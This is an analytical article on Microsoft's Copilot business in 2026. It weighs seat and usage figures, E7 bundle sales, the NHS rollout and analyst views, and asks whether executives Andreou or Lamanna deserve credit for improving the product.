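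April to June is also the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when sales staff usually hurry to close large contracts. A comparison with the same quarter in 2025 would best allow for this, but in July Nadella and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, compared the additions only with those of the previous quarter.

The E7 bundle, which includes Copilot, also went on sale that spring. Microsoft (2026) said in July that hundreds of large customers had bought millions of E7 seats within two months of its launch. If those seats count towards the 30 million, as seems likely, E7 could account for a large part of the quarter's growth, though it is hard to say how large because some of the buyers would already have had Copilot. E7 also includes security software and Agent 365, which some customers may have wanted more than Copilot.

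A few very large organisations also contributed to the growth in seats. Nadella named NHS England with 505,000 staff, EY with 400,000 on E7 and HSBC with 200,000, as well as ten organisations that had each bought at least 60,000 seats. Together they account for at least 1.7 million seats, which would be about a sixth of the seats added that quarter if all of them were new.

Some of the biggest customers had reasons to buy Copilot beyond saving their own staff time. Accenture, KPMG and EY all advise other companies on AI, and that advice is easier to sell if they use the tools themselves. Accenture had more than 740,000 seats by April, and KPMG was extending Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000. Including every planned seat, the three firms account for about 1.4 million, or nearly 5% of the June total. HSBC's purchase is better evidence that an ordinary business expects to benefit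 from using Copilot.

### No seat figure in October

Bank of America analyst Tal Liani asked on the October earnings call whether Microsoft had disclosed the Copilot numbers. Hood said the company had not given an update and had instead talked about "momentum in revenue and usage", according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

The company had given a number in each of the three previous quarters, so its silence suggests that growth may have slowed. A slower summer would be fairly normal after a rush to sign contracts in June. Microsoft may also want investors to pay less attention to seats now that it charges for usage as well.

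Microsoft's revenue figures don't settle whether the retooling has worked or how much of the result is Andreou's. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the October press release, reported that revenue from Microsoft 365's commercial cloud products grew by 17%. Hood told investors that this beat expectations because of GitHub Copilot, which Andreou doesn't run. In July, before Microsoft rearranged its financial reporting in September, she had discussed GitHub Copilot's sales as part of Azure. Hood also said that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated, but she was combining the products for office workers, programmers and security staff.

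One disappointment was poor sales of E3, a cheaper Microsoft 365 plan, and of products sold on their own, which Hood blamed on "weaker sales execution". Growth in total Microsoft 365 seats slipped from 6% to 5%. She said the company was still learning to balance its traditional sales work with selling Copilot, E7 and usage-based products. The campaign for the expensive products may have taken attention away from the cheaper ones.

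Large companies were still signing up. In October, Volkswagen announced plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, one of the largest deployments in Europe. The published totals do not include these seats because the announcement came after the quarter had ended.

### Do people use the seats their employers buy?

Usage is a better early sign of whether a product has improved than the number of seats sold. A company can pay for 10,000 seats and find that half its staff don't use them. It will probably buy fewer when the contract ends, but until then Microsoft counts all 10,000.

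Microsoft has made many claims about Copilot use, nearly all of them ratios. In July, Nadella said conversations per user had almost doubled in a year and weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". In October, he said daily users had risen by nearly 50% in one quarter and more than fivefold in a year. He didn't give the number of daily users or explain what counted as engagement.

The comparison with Outlook depends heavily on who is in the average. Most office workers with Outlook open it every week. If an equal share of people with Copilot seats open Copilot every week, Microsoft has achieved something remarkable. But if the figure covers only people who opened Copilot that week, it leaves out everyone with a seat who didn't.

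Nadella also said that new customers now reach "high usage" within days, compared with months a year earlier. He defined high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. Someone who asks Copilot one question in a month would count as active. Staff in the British government's trial came close to the 80% threshold while making little use of Copilot in Excel, so a customer can come close even if Copilot does little to help with its spreadsheets.

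The merger of the apps may have affected the October figure for daily users. In August, Microsoft began moving people from the old consumer app into the work app. If Nadella was counting everyone in the merged app, some of the new daily users had only moved from one Microsoft product to another. He was talking about people getting "real work done", which suggests business users, but he didn't say he had excluded consumers.

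Microsoft's costs are some evidence that use has grown. Hood said in July that the profit margin of the division that then included Microsoft 365 had fallen slightly as people used Copilot more, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a cost to its investors. The lower margin doesn't show how the use was spread among customers, since a few people running long agent jobs can cost as much as thousands who ask for summaries.

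Usage-based billing should eventually give better evidence, because businesses are unlikely to keep paying for work they don't value. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of Copilot customers using paid credits grew by more than 75% between July and September. But the starting point was low. Nadella had said in July that Microsoft began charging for Cowork that month and that thousands of customers were already paying.

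Brad Reback, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, asked in October whether office workers would accept usage charges as quickly as programmers had. Hood expected the change to be slower outside coding. Nadella said programmers were already accustomed to paying for what they used, while customers buying Copilot still had to learn when the licence was enough.

### Are customers more satisfied?

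Microsoft says user satisfaction doubled over the three quarters to June, then rose by nearly another 20% by September. The company did not publish the scores, so satisfaction may still be low despite the large improvement. If the original score was 20 out of 100, for example, it would now be nearly 48.

The timing also makes it harder to credit Andreou with the improvement. He ran the Copilot experience for only about three and a half of the nine months in which satisfaction doubled. The further rise from July to September came entirely under him, and the merger began during that period. But he presented the super app only five days before the quarter ended, so the app can't explain much of that gain.

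Individual customers have praised the newer Copilot. AT&T has about 18,000 seats and relies on them for the "lion's share" of its personal productivity automation, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's reporting. Peter Fidler, who runs the New York technology company WCA Technologies, told Millward that his budgeting and planning spreadsheets were now "absolutely remarkable" and would otherwise have taken weeks. His praise is encouraging because Excel was one of the programs customers had complained about most. But Fidler's company sells Microsoft products, and one user's account can't establish how often Copilot still gets formulas wrong.

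On a July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Wood asked Nadella whether customers were moving from pilots to wider use. Nadella talked about the new agents, faster adoption and heavier use, but didn't say what share of customers had done so. Earlier in the call, he had said that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their office staff had grown by nearly 75% in a quarter. That suggests many were moving beyond trials, though he didn't give the starting number.

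### The NHS rollout

England's National Health Service (NHS) is the best-known new customer. Nadella announced the rollout in June, and Herrera presented it as proof that large, regulated organisations trust Microsoft to deliver AI securely. Microsoft calls it the largest deployment of its kind in healthcare. The rollout was still under way in late July, and the 505,000 staff it covers make up less than 2% of the June seat total.

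Nadella said that a trial had shown Copilot saving NHS employees an average of 43 minutes a day. In a separate trial, British civil servants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day.

Clinicians may have more to gain than civil servants, since they write a lot of letters and notes. But Nadella did not tell investors how the trial had measured the saving. If staff estimated it themselves, they may have overstated it. For 505,000 people, saving 43 minutes each would total about 360,000 hours a day, compared with about 220,000 for 26 minutes. An error of that size would matter to a health service deciding whether Copilot is worth its cost.

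The trial also came before the rollout, so the staff who took part probably used versions that Andreou had done little to change. The NHS's decision to buy is a success for Microsoft during his time in the job, but his team released the app three months later, so the decision can't be a judgment of it.

### Consumers

Nadella's report of a tenfold increase in daily users is confusing, but the January earnings call shows that it referred to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. He claimed an increase of nearly three times in a year for the consumer app.

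Even after that growth, the app remained far behind ChatGPT. Nadella gave no separate user figure for consumer Copilot in July or October. The August merger makes such a figure harder to produce, because people can now use personal and work accounts in the same app.

Home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 show little sign of a revival. They grew by 6% in the year to December 2025, and by 7% in the years to March and June 2026. Revenue rose much faster, but Hood attributed a good part of that to an earlier price increase. The subscriptions include Word, Excel and online storage, so many households would keep paying whatever they thought of Copilot. The figures give no reason to think that Andreou's changes had brought in many new consumers by the summer, although by then Microsoft was concentrating on people who use Copilot for work.

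### Reactions to the September app

Early commentary on the super app was mostly about Microsoft's strategy. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, a Windows Central analysis, called the app a strategic reset and a move towards a simpler, more unified assistant. Bishop described it as a new push to get people to use Copilot. Both articles appeared on launch day, when most customers could not yet try the new agents, so they are of limited use in judging how well the agents work.

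A week later, Nadella told staff that customers and partners had responded strongly. He said this while announcing Roslansky's departure, when he had good reason to sound confident. A fair test would give the old and new versions the same spreadsheets and presentations and have someone score the results without knowing which version produced them. The British trial did something similar with eleven people, and repeating it with many more would be useful.

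### What analysts think

Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies told Herrera in June that Microsoft had "the best distribution in software and tech", but that the general perception of Copilot was that "it stinks". He thought Microsoft had also wasted time by keeping its consumer and business AI teams apart. He noted that some fund managers were selling its shares to make room for Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

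Thill's two remarks are compatible because Microsoft already sells software to most large companies and can add Copilot to a contract even if employees have heard bad things about it. The number of seats can therefore double before the product's reputation improves. Andreou's harder task is to make employees want to use Copilot once their employer has bought it.

Chad Morganlander, a portfolio manager at Washington Crossing Advisors, was more positive. He told Herrera that Microsoft was removing layers of bureaucracy and focusing more on the product and its users. His firm owns Microsoft shares, but the merged teams and cancelled features are consistent with his account.

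In the spring, Liani argued that Copilot could succeed as part of a bundle if it was merely good enough. The results since then support his view more than any other analyst's. E7 sold millions of seats within two months, and by October thousands of customers had bought it. His question about the missing seat number suggests he still wanted firmer evidence.

Karl Keirstead of UBS had doubted that a company of Microsoft's size could move as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the October call, he praised the forecast that Azure would grow by 49% to 50%, but he did not ask about Copilot, so his praise does not show that he has changed his mind about it. Most of the other questions on the call also concerned Azure, models or profits.

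### What other executives contributed

Several changes could have made businesses buy more Copilot seats. The table shows when each became available and whether that was early enough to affect the June count.

| Change | When customers got it | Executive most responsible | Could it have raised the June count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | From September 2025 | Lamanna | Yes |
| Agent mode as the default in Office | April 2026 | Lamanna | Yes |
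| E7 bundle | Spring 2026 | Althoff, for sales | Yes |
| General release of Cowork | June 2026 | Andreou or Lamanna, depending on the account | A little, since it came two weeks before the count |
| Merged Copilot app | From August 2026 | Andreou | No, except through advance publicity |
| Super app | From 25 September 2026 | Andreou | No, except through advance publicity |

Lamanna has the strongest claim to credit for the improvement in Office. He argued for adding Anthropic's models while Andreou was still working on the consumer chatbot, and the first ones arrived six months before Andreou's promotion. Agent mode, which Lamanna made the default, reached all users of Word, Excel and PowerPoint about five weeks after the promotion. These changes address the complaints that business customers had made.

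Roslansky, who ran Microsoft 365 Copilot before the March reorganisation, also deserves some credit. Nadella praised him and his team for bringing product, engineering and design work together and adding new abilities to Copilot.

Althoff was responsible for the sales effort. Microsoft spent more on advertising Copilot in the first quarter of 2026, and Hood credited that quarter's faster seat growth to "strong execution and improving product quality", without saying how much each contributed. In July, Microsoft also set up the Frontier Company, an organisation of 6,000 specialists who work inside customers' businesses to build AI systems. Microsoft had tested the approach in more than 330 projects over the previous year, so this too began before Andreou's promotion.

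Andreou may have helped the June figures in ways that are harder to measure. A company signing a multi-year contract wants to know where the product is going, and "one Copilot" is easier to explain to a board than a dozen. The engineers in his pillar also probably contributed to some of the improvements in speed and quality that Microsoft reported, though nobody outside the company can say which ones. Three and a half months was enough time to fix a few annoyances, but not to rebuild an assistant used in thousands of companies.

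Later results should make Andreou's share clearer. October to December is the first quarter in which customers could use the merged app throughout, and the Office programs inside it became generally available halfway through. If use rises and companies renew their seats, he will have a better claim to the result. But new OpenAI and Anthropic models arrived in the same months, so the app's design will be only one of several possible causes.

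### The October changes

Roslansky announced on 1 October that he would leave Microsoft at the end of the year, after nearly 18 years at LinkedIn and its parent company, and would advise Nadella until then. He said that leading the next phase properly would mean "being in Redmond full time, every day", and that he did not want to move his family from the San Francisco Bay Area. Andreou also lives mainly in California, in the Los Angeles area.

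Nadella divided three of Roslansky's senior managers between Lamanna and Andreou:

- Sumit Chauhan, who runs the Office product group and has been at Microsoft for about 30 years, now reports to Lamanna.
- Lan Ye, the president in charge of Teams, also reports to Lamanna.
- Jon Friedman, the chief design officer for Microsoft 365, reports to Andreou.

Andreou gains from this because the person who leads the design of Office now works for him. He can make a button or a Copilot panel look and behave the same in Excel as in the Copilot app, without persuading another division's designers.

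Lamanna gained more than Andreou. He now manages the people who build Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams, and was already responsible for much of the technology underneath those products. Parekh reports that Lamanna's organisation has about 25,000 people, more than three times as many as a year earlier, and that colleagues talk about him as a possible successor to Nadella. Andreou's organisation had 11,000 people in June. The figures are from different months, but moving a design team is unlikely to have closed the gap.

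The change could make Andreou's work easier or harder. In March, he needed the agreement of three executives who shared control of Office and the Copilot platform. Now he can settle many questions with Lamanna alone. But Lamanna controls far more of the engineers who would carry out their decisions, which could put Andreou at a disadvantage when the two disagree. Andreou still reports directly to Nadella and can appeal to him.

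Parekh also says Lamanna's organisation includes "Copilot engineering", part of which Nadella had assigned to Andreou in March. Nadella could have moved some of those engineers since then, or the phrase could refer to the platform engineers Lamanna already had. Either way, the boundary between the two jobs remains unclear.

### Who "fixed" Copilot?

Two prominent articles from 2026 associate different people with fixing Copilot. In June, Herrera profiled Andreou in Fortune as the executive Nadella was trusting to fix it. In October, The Information published an article on how Lamanna "fixed Copilot" and won over Nadella. The headlines do not strictly contradict each other, because Fortune's describes an assignment and The Information's describes a result.

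The accounts conflict over who deserves credit for Copilot Cowork. Herrera lists its launch among Andreou's achievements since March, while The Information credits Lamanna with driving both Cowork and Autopilot, according to Parekh. Microsoft announced Cowork on 9 March, eight days before Andreou's promotion, and Millward notes that Lamanna helped present it. But Andreou told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that his own teams had built it. Most likely, people from both organisations worked on Cowork, with Lamanna starting it as a business product and Andreou sharing responsibility for it by its general release in June.

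More of the credit for Autopilot seems to belong to Lamanna. Omar Shahine, who leads Autopilot, talks to Lamanna every day about rival agents such as Meta's Muse. But Andreou presented Autopilot to the public in September as part of the super app, and his organisation designs the way people use it.

Herrera's profile also gives Andreou too much credit for scaling back the Copilot icons that annoyed Windows users. Davuluri made that decision as head of Windows. The Information's headline gives Lamanna too much credit. Lamanna addressed the worst complaints about Excel and PowerPoint, but he did not choose the sales incentives or merge the confusing apps, and researchers were still finding security flaws in Copilot in December.

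Each article appeared soon after its subject gained power, and a profile tends to give its subject most of the credit. On the evidence up to December, Lamanna did more to improve the work Copilot produces in Office, and Andreou did more to combine a confusing set of products into one. Businesses bought most of the new seats before they could use that single product.

Andreou appears to have kept the same role into early December. Dividing the credit will be harder from now on, especially for Excel, where the chief designer reports to Andreou and the head of the programmers reports to Lamanna.
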